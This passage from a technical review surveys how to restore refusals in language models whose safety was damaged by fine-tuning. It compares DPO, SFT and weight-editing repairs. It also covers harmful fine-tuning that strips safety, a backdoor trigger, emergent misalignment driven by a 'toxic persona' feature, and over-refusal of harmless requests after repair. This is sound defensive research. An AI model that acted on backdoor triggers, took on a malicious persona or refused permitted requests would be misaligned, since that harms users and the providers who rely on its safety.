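Preferred answers can also become less likely on prompts outside the training data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average likelihoods of both preferred and rejected answers fell on a test set. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) identifies interference between pairs as another possible cause, because an update on one pair also changes the likelihood of similar answers elsewhere. Refusals seem particularly prone to this because the same stock phrase may be preferred for one prompt and rejected for another, in which case training would both raise and lower its likelihood.

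Other results show that DPO often raises refusals. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) used DPO on about 2,000 safety examples and cut the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models by 10% to 30%. According to *The Alignment Veto* (2025), OLMo-32B refused more culturally sensitive questions after its DPO stage than before it. Razin and colleagues do not claim that catastrophic displacement is universal.

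*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) goes further and argues that displacement can be a normal part of learning. A model that learns a complex preference, such as how to follow instructions well, may need to spread probability over many good answers, which lowers the likelihood of each one. The argument seems weaker for plainly harmful requests, because the total probability of refusing still has to rise even if the model spreads it over many refusals.

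The oldest fix is an SFT term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes two methods from around the same time as DPO, SLiC-HF and RRHF, that already combine a comparison between answers with a term for raising the likelihood of a good one. With DPO, the combined loss is

L = L_DPO + c · L_SFT

Razin and colleagues set the SFT term's weight, c, to 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma. At the start of training with β = 0.1, DPO gives a weight of 0.05 each to raising the preferred answer's log-probability and lowering the rejected one's. If the SFT loss is summed over tokens, adding it increases the weight on the preferred answer to 0.15 when c = 0.1 and to 1.05 when c = 1. As DPO's gradient shrinks, the SFT term makes up even more of the update. Adding this term therefore makes DPO more like SFT, and the model may copy any faults in the preferred answers.

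*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai et al., 2025) argues that DPO's loss is poorly suited to learning refusals. Its alternative, DOOR, also trains the model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps DPO's comparison of preferred and rejected responses but changes how DPO is optimized, partly because DPO depends strongly on the SFT model it starts from.

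Heavy filtering can make preference training less effective outside safety. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) applied the CHES filter to general preference data for Llama 3 8B. Keeping half of the pairs gave scores of 6.16 and 11.93 on two measures of alignment, compared with 8.13 and 13.91 for keeping 90%. The paper recommends training differently on difficult pairs instead of discarding them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps ambiguous pairs, using them as comparisons that guide training without applying DPO's loss to them directly, though it still describes displacement as a critical issue for direct alignment methods. Discarding pairs probably does less harm in a safety repair, since new pairs of refusals and harmful answers are easy to make.

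### When is a damaged model exposed?

No published study appears to have measured likelihood displacement in a deliberately damaged model, so we have to infer from these experiments how susceptible such a model is. The source of the preference pairs probably matters most.

If a damaged model generates both answers in a preference pair, both will often be harmful. If it refuses each prompt 25% of the time and its two answers are independent, 56% of pairs will contain two harmful answers, 38% will contain one harmful answer and one refusal, and 6% will contain two refusals. Mixed pairs are probably rarer in practice, because a model tends to refuse some prompts nearly always and others hardly ever. For Llama in Razin and colleagues' experiment, the same calculation predicts that 55% of pairs would contain two refusals, but over 70% did.

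A preference pair made of two harmful answers contains no refusal for the model to learn from. In the intact models, training on pairs of two non-refusals lowered the refusal rate. A badly damaged model already refuses less often, so this training is more likely to replace one harmful answer with another than to reduce refusals much further.

Curated pairs that set a refusal against a harmful answer should be much less likely to cause displacement, because the gold pairs did not cause it in either model. Zhang and colleagues' repair pairs fall between these cases, since the preferred answer only had to be more benign than the rejected one. However, displacement probably does not explain most of the repairs that made their models less safe, because those repairs mainly used SFT and ORPO, which directly raise the likelihood of the preferred answers.

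The risk could also grow as a repair succeeds. If a provider first restores refusals with SFT and then runs DPO on the model's own answers, most pairs will contain two refusals, as in Razin and colleagues' experiment. The provider could avoid this by keeping harmful answers from the damaged model and using them as the rejected answers.

### Signs of failure during training

DPO's loss is a poor warning of lost refusals because it fell in the runs that destroyed them. The margin between the preferred and rejected answers has the same weakness. A provider should instead record the log-likelihood of each answer separately. If both fall, displacement is under way, but the filtered runs show that refusals can still increase. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a more informative measure, refusal probability, which is the sum of the probabilities of a fixed set of refusals. It should rise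 on harmful prompts and stay near zero on harmless ones, including those that sound dangerous.

The most direct check for a drop in refusals is to generate answers to harmful prompts outside the training data at several points during training. With 65 prompts, about as many as Razin and colleagues held out, a refusal rate near 75% has a standard error of about 5 points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to detect a gradual decline. With 500 prompts, the standard error is about 2 points. The test should also include harmless prompts. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) tracks refusals of both harmful and benign prompts across training checkpoints. *DOG-DPO* (2026), which selects safety pairs before running DPO, checks its models on 250 safe prompts.

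Divergence from the reference model is harder to interpret during safety repair. If the reference is the damaged model, divergence on harmful prompts has to rise for the repair to work. A sudden jump, as in Lim and colleagues' KTO runs, is more worrying. So is a steady rise on harmless prompts, where the model's answers should hardly change.

A single successful run may also be due to luck. Over three runs of DPO on all pairs, the change in the preferred answers' log-likelihood had a standard deviation of 5.3 for Gemma and 22.1 for Llama, whose average change was −48.1. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* similarly found that results for one of its models, Fanar, were sensitive to the random seed. Repeating a repair with at least three seeds and testing each resulting model before deployment would show whether the settings are reliable.

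## Are preference pairs needed, or will a few safe answers do?

A few safe answers can often teach a damaged model to refuse direct harmful requests again, without rejected answers for comparison. In two studies, SFT on between one and 50 refusals was enough. The evidence on emergent misalignment is more mixed. Short training on good answers removes most of the misalignment on standard tests, but some misbehaviour remains, and one researcher reports that good answers failed unless training also included bad ones.

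### Repair with a single refusal

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) damaged several chat models and then repaired each with one example. The example pairs a question about how to bypass system security checks with a two-sentence refusal. They trained on it for ten passes at a learning rate of 0.00002, so the repair took ten updates and a minute or two of GPU time.

They chose the example from 256 harmful requests with refusals written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their search looked for the example that minimizes

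average KL(π_safe, π_rep) on harmful prompts + average KL(π_dam, π_rep) on task prompts + λ‖w‖²

where π_safe is the original model, π_dam the damaged model, and π_rep the model after SFT on the examples that w selects. The first term favours a repaired model that treats harmful prompts as the original did. The second favours one that still handles the customer's task as the damaged model does. The third steadies the search and is the same for every single example.

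The table shows results after fine-tuning on a mix of database queries (SQL) and 100 harmful examples. The ASRs are percentages of 330 harmful requests.

| Model | Original ASR | Damaged ASR | Repaired ASR | Recovered share | SQL score before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 96.7 | 0.0 | 102% | 97.3 and 97.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.2 | 17.0 | 109% | 85.3 and 85.3 |
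| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1 | 99.4 | 10.3 | 102% | 99.1 and 99.1 |

Each model ended slightly below its original ASR. Mistral, the least safe to begin with, still answered 17% of the requests. The repair seems to restore the safety training a model already had and add little to it.

More harmful data did not prevent the recovery. After Llama 3.1 had trained on 1,000 harmful examples, its ASR was 99.4%, and the single refusal brought it to 0%. The repair also worked when the harmful data included the repair question with a harmful answer. Another Llama model had a backdoor, meaning that a trigger phrase made it answer 92.7% of harmful requests. The repair reduced that rate to 0% without using the trigger. GPT-4.1's ASR fell from 96.4% to 0% with ten examples, the fewest OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts.

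The choice of example matters, but not very much. On a Llama 2 model with an ASR of 95.2%, refusals of three general requests, such as how to cause damage, lowered the ASR to between 0% and 0.3%. A refusal about malware lowered it to 16.4%, and one about personal financial advice to 15.2%. A host without the original model or the harmful data could therefore skip the search and write a general refusal by hand. Even an hh-rlhf example that barely counts as a refusal, answering "Tell me something bad" by saying that it doesn't understand the request, brought both Llama models to 0%.

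Adding more safety examples hardly improved safety and noticeably lowered the SQL score. Similarly, *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that mixing too many safety examples into ordinary fine-tuning led models to reject harmless queries. Zhang, He and colleagues compared their repair with seven other defences, none of them preference methods, on Llama 2, whose ASR had risen to 15.4% after SQL training alone. Their repair and one of the seven lowered it to 0%, but the other defence needed 2.45 hours of extra GPU time.

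The recovery may be less dependable than these results suggest. OneShot, apparently the same method, hardly worked on the most heavily damaged model in the *TRACE* study, so ten updates may be enough for some kinds of damage but not others. Zhang, He and colleagues also did not test whether the repaired models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Scores for general knowledge, conversation and the customers' tasks fell by less than half a point, so the models were not refusing everything, but they may still refuse sensitive questions.

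### Why so little data can be enough

Guo and colleagues found a similar recovery after benign fine-tuning, in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models that had received extra safety training beforehand. Ten safety examples returned the ASR to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. At their settings of eight examples per update and five passes, that is about 10 and 35 updates, respectively.

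A fully fine-tuned model can learn to refuse again after 5,000 examples and still be of little use. The benign training had already cut Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 63–66% to 28–31%, and guessing would give 25%. The recovery itself had little effect on most benchmark scores, though accuracy on the BoolQ reading test fell by 11 points in one Llama model and 13 in one Qwen model. The models damaged with LoRA had kept most of their ability, and their recovery changed no benchmark by more than about 2 points.

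Guo and colleagues attribute the quick recovery to refusal signals that survive the damage but lose out in the late layers. They tested this with activation patching, which copies part of one model's internal state into another. They gave the safe and damaged models the same harmful prompt. At one layer, they replaced the damaged model's state at the start of its answer with the safe model's. They then measured the refusal margin m, which is the highest score of any refusal word minus the highest score of any compliance word. The share of the margin restored is

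(m_patched − m_damaged) / (m_safe − m_damaged)

Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the margin. Copying it in the other direction made the safe model favour compliance.

The 96.9% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a result near 100% was almost guaranteed. A model computes its word scores directly from the final layer's state, so copying that state from the safe model nearly copies its scores too. Copying earlier states restored less, which is more informative because it suggests that the damaged model's later layers were still pushing it towards compliance. A separate measurement also points to the late layers. After fine-tuning, refusals became 11.2 times as sensitive to small weight changes in part of the last layer, while answers to science questions became only 1.2 times as sensitive.

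The best evidence that refusals survive harmful fine-tuning is that a refusal-style opening phrase restores many of them without any training. Guo and colleagues found that the phrase lowered the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in a Llama model trained on 10,000 safety examples before the harmful fine-tuning, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one trained on only 256. More thorough safety training seems to preserve more refusals that can be recovered.

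Survival alone doesn't explain why one refusal about security checks should restore refusals about weapons or fraud. Zhang, He and colleagues examined the gradients from refusals. In Llama 3.1, the main directions for a single general refusal overlapped by 0.83 to 0.88 with those for the average of all 256 refusals, where 1 would be complete overlap. Training on one refusal therefore changes the model in much the same way as training on hundreds. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of updates needed depends on how many directions matter, not on the size of the model. The proof concerns how fast the model learns its training example, so the evidence that one refusal restores refusals on other topics comes from the measured overlap and the ASRs.

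A toy model shows how this could work, and what could go wrong. Suppose that a refusal's lead over compliance is

lead = a · h − b

where h is the strength of the model's internal signal that a request is harmful, a is how much the model heeds that signal, and b is its general readiness to comply. The model refuses if the lead is positive. The original model has a = 8 and b = 4, and damage lowers a to 2. Training on one clearly harmful request, with h = 1, raises a and lowers b by equal amounts, because both changes help equally on that request. The lead there is back at its original value when a = 5 and b = 1.

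| Request | h | Original lead | Damaged lead | Repaired lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | 1 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Sensitive but harmless | 0.4 | −0.8 | −3.2 | 1 |
| Ordinary task | 0 | −4 | −4 | −1 |

The repaired model refuses every clearly harmful request and still does ordinary tasks, as in the experiments. But it also refuses the sensitive harmless request, which the original model answered. With more training on the refusal, it would start refusing ordinary tasks too. Zhang, He and colleagues saw something similar when they applied the correction directly to a model's weights and varied the size of the correction. At 1.0 to 1.2 times the standard size, it restored safety without hurting task performance, but above 1.2 the model began to reject harmless requests. Adding harmless requests with helpful answers to the repair data should help keep b where it was.

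### Reversing emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, the model gives harmful or malicious answers to ordinary questions, so a good repair has to teach it to answer well again rather than to refuse. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that a little SFT on good answers can largely repair this. They made OpenAI's GPT-4o misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and then trained it on correct answers for 35 steps of four examples each. Training on secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to the insecure code, reduced it to 0.5%.

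Those figures come from 44 prompts, including one that asks what the model would do as ruler of the world. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some had not returned to the original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Good answers on an unrelated topic seem to suppress the broad misbehaviour, but they leave more of the insecure coding that caused it than secure code does.

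Wang and colleagues' explanation resembles the one for refusals. They found an internal feature that is most active on speech by morally questionable characters, and named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the damaged models. If bad examples mainly strengthen a character the model had already learned in pretraining, a few good examples may be enough to weaken it again.

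A low score on such a test doesn't prove the problem is gone. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good data, the toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score was still zero. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), later fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless data appeared to cure emergent misalignment, but the models could still show it when a prompt resembled the original bad data. A provider that knows which data caused the damage should therefore include prompts resembling it in its tests.

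In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question whether fast realignment is robust. They trained Qwen 2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. In the initial experiment, 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice hardly brought it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned again in the final round.

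Rao and colleagues state in their abstract that rapid realignment largely disappeared after this correction, but their detailed results still show the model realigning soon after the switch to safe advice. It was mainly the model's resistance to being damaged again that disappeared. Their results give good reason to match the lengths of safe and harmful answers in such experiments, but do not overturn the finding that a few good answers can reverse emergent misalignment. Their evidence comes from one base model and eight test questions, with 50 answers to each.

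### Do bad examples help?

The main argument for negative examples comes from Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*. The method is meant to prevent emergent misalignment while a model trains on data that would otherwise cause it. Its loss is

L = L_SFT + 0.1 · L_DPO

Here the SFT term teaches the new task, which was writing code that cheats in the experiment. For the DPO term, a frozen copy of the model flags the model's unethical answers, which become the rejected answers. The preferred answers are ethical alternatives to the same questions. Qwen3 4B finished with an average alignment score of 91 out of 100, compared with 85 without any protection, and learned the coding task about as well.

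Kolář writes that attempts to steer the model with SFT alone, without negative examples, "were not successful", but gives no scores. Even if the failure is real, it may not apply to repair. During the damaging training, good answers have to counteract a constant supply of bad code, and penalizing the resulting bad answers could make the difference. Once that training has ended, no more bad code is counteracting the good answers, which is probably why good answers alone worked for Wang and colleagues.

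Kolář also applied the combined loss to models that were already misaligned, and every one recovered. Kolář reports no comparison with SFT alone for that experiment, so we can't tell whether the negative examples were necessary. The benefit in the main experiment was also modest. Steering the model's internal signals, with no preference loss, scored 90, and the judge sometimes gave 85 or 90 to answers it merely disagreed with.

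*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports the opposite result for a small Brazilian Portuguese model that nobody had deliberately damaged. Three attempts to make it refuse harmful requests with DPO failed, and SFT then succeeded. In the best-documented DPO attempt, on an earlier version of the model, each pair contrasted a refusal with the model's own harmful answer. Training accuracy reached about 100%, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

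Menezes and colleagues explain that DPO's training measures compare two complete answers, whereas a model's behaviour depends on the first word it generates. These measures may also fail to reflect behaviour because they track change from a reference model, usually the starting model. With that reference, DPO's accuracy is the share of pairs in which the refusal has become more likely relative to the harmful answer since training began, so it can reach 100% while the harmful answer is still far more likely than the refusal.

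The reported numbers fit this explanation. The reward margin, βm, ended at 1.03 with β = 0.1, so refusals had gained about 10 points of log-likelihood relative to the harmful answers. In the earlier worked example, the refusal needed to gain 30 to become as likely as the harmful answer. A DPO margin has no maximum, although Menezes and colleagues call this one perfect. The pairs still had a gradient weight of about 0.26, roughly half their starting value, so DPO still had a training signal. The learning rate was 0.000001, a thirtieth of the rate that Zhang and colleagues used in the direct comparison. A higher rate or longer training might have produced refusals.

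The failure is therefore weak evidence against DPO, but the success shows that SFT can restore safe responses without preference pairs. The final training set had no rejected answers. It combined 1,539 refusals with 280 helpful answers to harmless requests, some of them sensitive, and 1,700 general examples. After training, the model responded safely to 97.2% of 218 harmful requests, up from between 1% and 3%, and wrongly refused 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

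### Is refusal the easier target?

Refusal of direct harmful requests is probably easier to restore than good behaviour in general. A few stock phrases suit almost any harmful request, and the first words of a response often determine whether the model complies. Good behaviour in general can't be reduced to a few phrases, because the right answer varies by subject, such as money or medicine. The experiments are consistent with this. Training on one to 50 refusals brought attack success rates back to the original level or below, while models repaired after emergent misalignment still showed some misalignment on broader tests.

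The two kinds of damage also seem partly separate. Rao and colleagues found that their misaligned model hardly changed on StrongREJECT, a test of direct harmful requests. A model can thus still refuse harmful requests while giving malicious advice, and a repair that restores refusals may not fix the advice.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the repairs of emergent misalignment, because researchers have tested them more broadly. Zhang, He and colleagues mainly counted answers to harmful requests, as did Guo and colleagues. They did not check whether the repaired models gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. With wider tests, their recoveries might also have looked less complete.

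### Would DPO keep its lead over good refusals?

DPO may have outperformed SFT in the direct comparison because the repair data did not consist of clear refusals. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the data matter as much as the method, but they did not repeat the comparison with every method using clear refusals.

Zhang, He and colleagues come closest to filling this gap. They searched 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, apparently the same collection as safe-rlhf, and picked one whose answer declines to help someone hide illegal activities. SFT on that example alone took a damaged Llama 3.1 from 95.5% to 0%. Zhang and colleagues used 950 unselected answers from the collection with LoRA, and their seriously damaged Llama models still scored 41–43%. The quality of the answers seems to have limited SFT more than the lack of rejected answers did.

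The two zeros are not equivalent, however. The original Llama 3.1 answered 1.5% of the requests in one study and 35% in the other, so zero was much easier to reach in the first. The recovered share, which partly adjusts for this difference, was about 102% for the single refusal and 79–85% for SFT on unselected answers, while DPO's ranged from slightly below zero to above 180%. Good refusals would probably let SFT match the original model's safety more reliably than DPO did, but they might not take the model as far below its original ASR as DPO's best runs did.

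A provider that wants a model safer than the original will probably need more than one refusal example, judging by Mistral's remaining 17%, but it still doesn't need preference pairs. The Brazilian model started with almost no refusals and learned them from SFT, though the data mixture mattered. When Menezes and colleagues raised the share of general examples from 10% to 50%, wrongful refusals fell from 32.4% to 5.9%. The model refused 14 of 16 harmful test requests instead of all 16, a difference too small to show that the extra general data made it less safe.

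## Can safety be restored without losing what customization taught?

Several methods that edit a damaged model's weights directly have restored most of its safety with little loss of performance on the customer's task. Preference training may be able to do the same, but there is hardly any evidence either way. No published study appears to report accuracy on a customized task after DPO, ORPO or KTO has repaired a deliberately damaged model.

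### The cost that general benchmarks miss

Customers fine-tune a model to add a skill it lacks. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained five chat models to turn questions into database queries, which raised their scores on this task from 0% to about 80%. Replacing a damaged model with the original would restore safety completely and keep its general knowledge intact, but the customer would lose everything the training had added, and general benchmarks would not show that loss.

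A better measure compares the skill left after repair with the skill that fine-tuning added:

retained share = (repaired score − original score) / (fine-tuned score − original score)

Measuring how much of the customization survives a repair requires the original model's score. One of Yang and colleagues' Mistral models scored 54.5 for summarizing dialogues before repair and 52.2 after, a fall of only 4%. But the original Mistral already scored 29.5, so the repair removed 2.3 of the 25 points that training had added, leaving 91% of the gain.

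Zhang and colleagues found that DPO lowered Llama's general benchmark scores, but they had fine-tuned their models only on harmful examples, so the models had no customized skill to lose.

### Preference training on customized models

Paramkusham applied DPO to small models already adapted to medicine, law or finance, using 5,000 pairs from hh-rlhf and the original model as the reference. The study measured domain skill by the loss and the share of tokens predicted correctly, which is a weaker test than checking whether whole answers are right. DPO left the ASR roughly unchanged, but this is little evidence of how well it can restore safety, because the adaptation had done little damage.

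The same study includes a rare comparison of DPO with a weight-based method, which added half of a separately trained safety update to each adapted model. The weight-based method raised the ASR by 1.3 percentage points on average, so it did no better than DPO. Mixing hh-rlhf's preferred answers into the domain data raised the ASR by 9.6 points. All three methods used hh-rlhf, which also gave poor results in Zhang and colleagues' repairs, so the data may have been the main problem.

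Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, used DPO in a more restricted way. They took the difference between a customized model's weights and those of its safe original, then trained a mask that keeps or drops each part of that difference:

repaired weights = safe weights + mask × (customized weights − safe weights)

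DPO adjusts only the mask, so it can cancel changes that customization made but cannot add new ones. Full fine-tuning on mathematics had raised a small Llama-type model's score on a school mathematics test from 1.3% to 15.1%, and the model scored 15.2% after the repair. A judge scored harmlessness by comparing the model's answers to harmful questions with those of an unaligned base model. On one question set, the repair raised the model's harmlessness score from 18.7 to 41.3, above the safe original's 33.8. For a model customized for programming, the score rose only from 11.1 to 19.2.

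Yi and colleagues designed the mask because they expected ordinary safety training to make a model forget its task. But they did not run ordinary DPO or SFT on the customized models, so their results do not show how much forgetting the mask prevents.

Some indirect evidence supports the concern. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO and KTO lowered accuracy on commonsense questions in a general alignment experiment. Some models gave the text of an answer option instead of choosing the option, as the task required, and some replied that they did not know.

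### Adding a retain loss

The usual protection against forgetting is a retain loss, an added training term on ordinary helpful data:

L = L_safety + w · L_retain

L_safety can be any objective for restoring safety, such as DPO or SFT on refusals. L_retain is normally the SFT loss on examples whose answers the model should still give, and w is the weight on that loss. DPO's reference model cannot replace L_retain, because DPO compares the trained model with the reference only on the prompts in its preference pairs. Its loss therefore does not measure changes in the model's answers to database questions.

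A toy calculation shows what w does. Let x run from 0 (the damaged model) to 1 (fully restored safety), and suppose that L_safety = (1 − x)² and L_retain = c · x², where c measures how sharply the repair hurts the task. The total is lowest at

x = 1 / (1 + w · c)

If c = 1, a weight of w = 0.1 gives 91% of the full repair, w = 1 gives 50%, and w = 10 gives 9%. If c = 0.01, even w = 10 gives 91%. The choice of w is therefore difficult only when the changes to the model that restore safety conflict with those the task needs.

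Leaving ordinary data out of safety training can severely damage a model's general abilities. Li and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter to restore refusals and tested its effect on the original Llama 3.1. When the training data included general instructions, the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test barely changed, from 68.3% to 68.0%. Without them, the score fell to 24.7%, about what guessing would give, because the model kept repeating the same tokens. The adapter trained without general instructions also failed to restore safety.

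The customer's own data would be the best retain data, but they are often unavailable. A provider may have promised to keep them private, and a host that receives a finished model from a third party never had them. The data may also contain the examples that caused the damage, and a retain loss would then preserve the harmful answers too. Filtering would not catch every harmful example, since GPT-4o, the best of five moderation tools that Yang and colleagues tried, missed 392 of 1,500 harmful questions.

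### Copying back selected weights

Preference training searches for new weights that give better answers. Yang and colleagues instead take values from the original safe model and copy a small number of them into the damaged one. Their method relies on a "harmful direction", which is the model's average internal state at the last token of a set of harmful prompts, measured two thirds of the way through its layers. Each round works as follows:

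1. Run 256 harmful prompts through the original and the damaged model, and compute the harmful direction in each.
2. Compute how a small change in each of the damaged model's weights would affect the similarity between the two directions.
3. Find the weights for which moving towards the original value would increase the similarity.
4. Of these, take the 0.2% with the strongest effect and set them to their original values.

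For example, suppose a weight was 0.50 in the original model and is 0.58 in the damaged one. The method can only restore it to 0.50, so the weight is a candidate for restoration only if lowering it would bring the directions closer together.

After five trial rounds, the researchers test the model on the customer's task. If the score has fallen by less than 5%, they run up to 15 more rounds and stop if the drop exceeds 5%. Otherwise they start again with a rollback in every round. The rollback uses 256 benign prompts from the customer's data to find the 20% of restored weights that most disturbed the model's internal state, then returns those weights to their customized values.

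Yang and colleagues tested the method on 125 models, covering five base models, five tasks and five levels of harmful data. The average ASR fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, while task scores fell by an average of 2.9% relative to their previous values. They also tested a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, that had been trained on database queries and 1,500 harmful examples. The method cut its ASR from 61.3% to 0.9% and lowered its accuracy on the queries from 83.4% to 82.1%.

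The small loss in task performance partly reflects the 5% limit, which requires a task test that many providers will not have. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a provider without one could not use the rollback. They needed the rollback in only nine cases and repeated those without it, but they kept the 5% limit. It is therefore uncertain how much task performance the method would lose if the provider could not test the customer's task.

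The method may also cause over-refusal. In Mistral, the similarity between the internal states for harmless and harmful prompts rose from 0.81 in the original model to 0.92 after repair. Yang and colleagues suggest that this increase is why some repaired models refused harmful requests that the originals had answered. It could also make a model refuse harmless requests, but they did not test this.

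Their comparison is more favourable to SFT than their summary suggests. They added refusals to the data for a task on recognizing AI-written abstracts, using as many refusals as harmful examples. The table averages their results over the five base models.

| Training data and repair | ASR | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 harmful examples, no repair | 56.2 | 96.8 |
| Refusals of similar questions added | 7.3 | 96.8 |
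| Original weights copied back | 3.1 | 93.1 |
| 500 harmful examples, no repair | 44.8 | 96.2 |
| Refusals of different questions added | 13.4 | 97.1 |
| Original weights copied back | 2.0 | 94.4 |

Copying weights restored more safety, but adding refusals to the training data did not reduce task performance. We would expect this from the formula, because training on the refusals together with the customer's data works like a retain loss. However, the test covered only this mixed training, and a separate repair after the damage might have reduced task performance.

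Yang and colleagues put more effort into testing RESTA, an older method that adds a "safety vector" to all of a model's weights. RESTA's default settings hardly reduced the ASR, so they trained a stronger vector, which brought the ASR close to zero but badly hurt performance on several tasks. They do not report adjusting how much of the vector to add, which might have given a better balance between safety and task performance. They did not compare their method with DPO.

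### Curvature-aware restoration

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, treat usefulness as a limit on the repair. They look for weights that make harmful text as unlikely as possible while the loss on the customer's data rises by no more than 0.1. Their update is

change in weights = H⁻¹ · ∇L_harmful

where ∇L_harmful is the direction that most quickly raises the loss on harmful text. H is the curvature of the retain loss, which shows how sharply that loss rises as each weight moves, like c in the toy calculation. Multiplying by its inverse makes the repair move furthest where the task is least sensitive.

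Suppose a repair can change two weights, and moving either one suppresses harmful text equally well. The retain loss has a curvature of 10 along the first weight and 0.1 along the second. Moving both by 0.5 gives one unit of suppression and raises the retain loss by ½(10 × 0.5² + 0.1 × 0.5²), or about 1.26. The curvature-aware update gets the same suppression by moving the first weight by 0.01 and the second by 0.99, which raises the retain loss by only about 0.05.

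A language model has too many weights for an exact H, so Bach and colleagues work with LoRA additions and estimate the curvature from how gradients change between nearby points. They tested the method on models trained on Dolly, a collection of 15,000 harmless instructions. The table gives the ASR in percent and the loss on held-out Dolly examples, where lower is better.

| Model | ASR: original, fine-tuned, repaired | Task loss: original, fine-tuned, repaired |
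|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4, 25.5, 3.0 | 1.9, 1.2, 1.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0, 24.7, 1.5 | 3.6, 1.2, 1.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0, 21.4, 0.0 | 2.5, 1.1, 1.3 |

The models kept roughly 86% to 92% of the improvement from fine-tuning, a range that is approximate because the losses have only one decimal place. Loss also does not measure how many answers were correct. The method worked less well after full fine-tuning, where it cut the ASR from 42.0% to 10.5% in Llama 3.1 and from 52.0% to 22.5% in Llama 2.

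Some of the recovery may come from undoing the customization, because the update also shrinks the LoRA addition slightly at every step, and shrinking it to zero would restore the original model. Bach and colleagues varied several other settings but not the amount of shrinkage, so its contribution is unclear.

They compared their method with GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on harmful text with a retain loss. None of the three weights they tried worked. The ASR stayed between 22% and 27%, and accuracy on a science test fell from about 52% to between 19% and 48%. GradDiff raised the loss on harmful text further than their method did, so smaller updates might have done less damage. Their method's benchmark scores in this comparison are also identical to those from the full fine-tuning experiment, so the table may mix results from two different models.

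GradDiff is a weak baseline because it does not teach the model to refuse. Bach and colleagues did not test DPO or SFT on refusals. For three methods that protect safety before or during fine-tuning, they changed the original papers' recommended settings only when necessary.

### TRACE

Li and colleagues train one LoRA addition, or patch, for each base model and add it to every customer's version. They call the method TRACE. It alternates between two steps:

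1. Fine-tune the base model a little further on harmful answers and ordinary instructions, to imitate what a customer might do.
2. Freeze the resulting model and train the patch on top of it, using refusals of harmful prompts and good answers to ordinary instructions.

The patch thus learns to restore refusals in models damaged to many different degrees. The second step is SFT with a retain loss, but it uses public data instead of the customer's. Li and colleagues used 5,000 harmful and 5,000 ordinary examples, and paired every harmful prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. Training took about 21 minutes, and adding the patch to a customer's model takes less than half a second.

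The next table shows results for Llama 3.1 models trained on a customer's task mixed with harmful examples. Each cell gives the ASR, then task accuracy, both in percent. SafeDelta, like Safe LoRA, removes parts of the customer's update that seem to threaten safety.

| Repair | Summaries | Database queries | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89, 47 | 80, 76 | 88, 40 |
| OneShot | 53, 47 | 65, 75 | 67, 40 |
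| RESTA | 87, 48 | 79, 76 | 79, 43 |
| Safe LoRA | 17, 8 | 7, 49 | 8, 33 |
| SafeDelta | 2, 37 | 2, 69 | 2, 2 |
| TRACE | 0, 47 | 2, 77 | 0, 40 |

Only TRACE combined a low attack success rate (ASR) with almost no loss of accuracy on all three tasks. On Qwen3.5 9B, it cut ASR from 96–99% to 0–6%, and accuracy fell by at most 1.7 points.

The mathematics results are weak evidence that the patch preserves a customized skill, because this customization seems to have made the model worse at mathematics. The original Llama 3.1 scored 75% on the same kind of problem in Bach and colleagues' tests, and Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have damaged this ability. The summaries and database queries are better tests. Li and colleagues leave over-refusal of ambiguous requests to future work.

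OneShot is the only repair in this comparison that retrains the customer's model on safety data, and it used a single refusal. TRACE used 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and as many ordinary examples. A fairer test would use SFT or DPO to train each damaged model on TRACE's data. Li and colleagues trained a patch on one heavily damaged model, and it failed when applied to others, but this shows only that such a patch transfers poorly.

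The weight-editing methods were tuned more carefully, over a range of repair strengths, on one harmful and one harmless customer model. With the same strength for both, RESTA's safety rate rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, but accuracy on the harmless customer's task fell from 50.4% to 6.3%. A provider that could choose a separate strength for each customer might do better.

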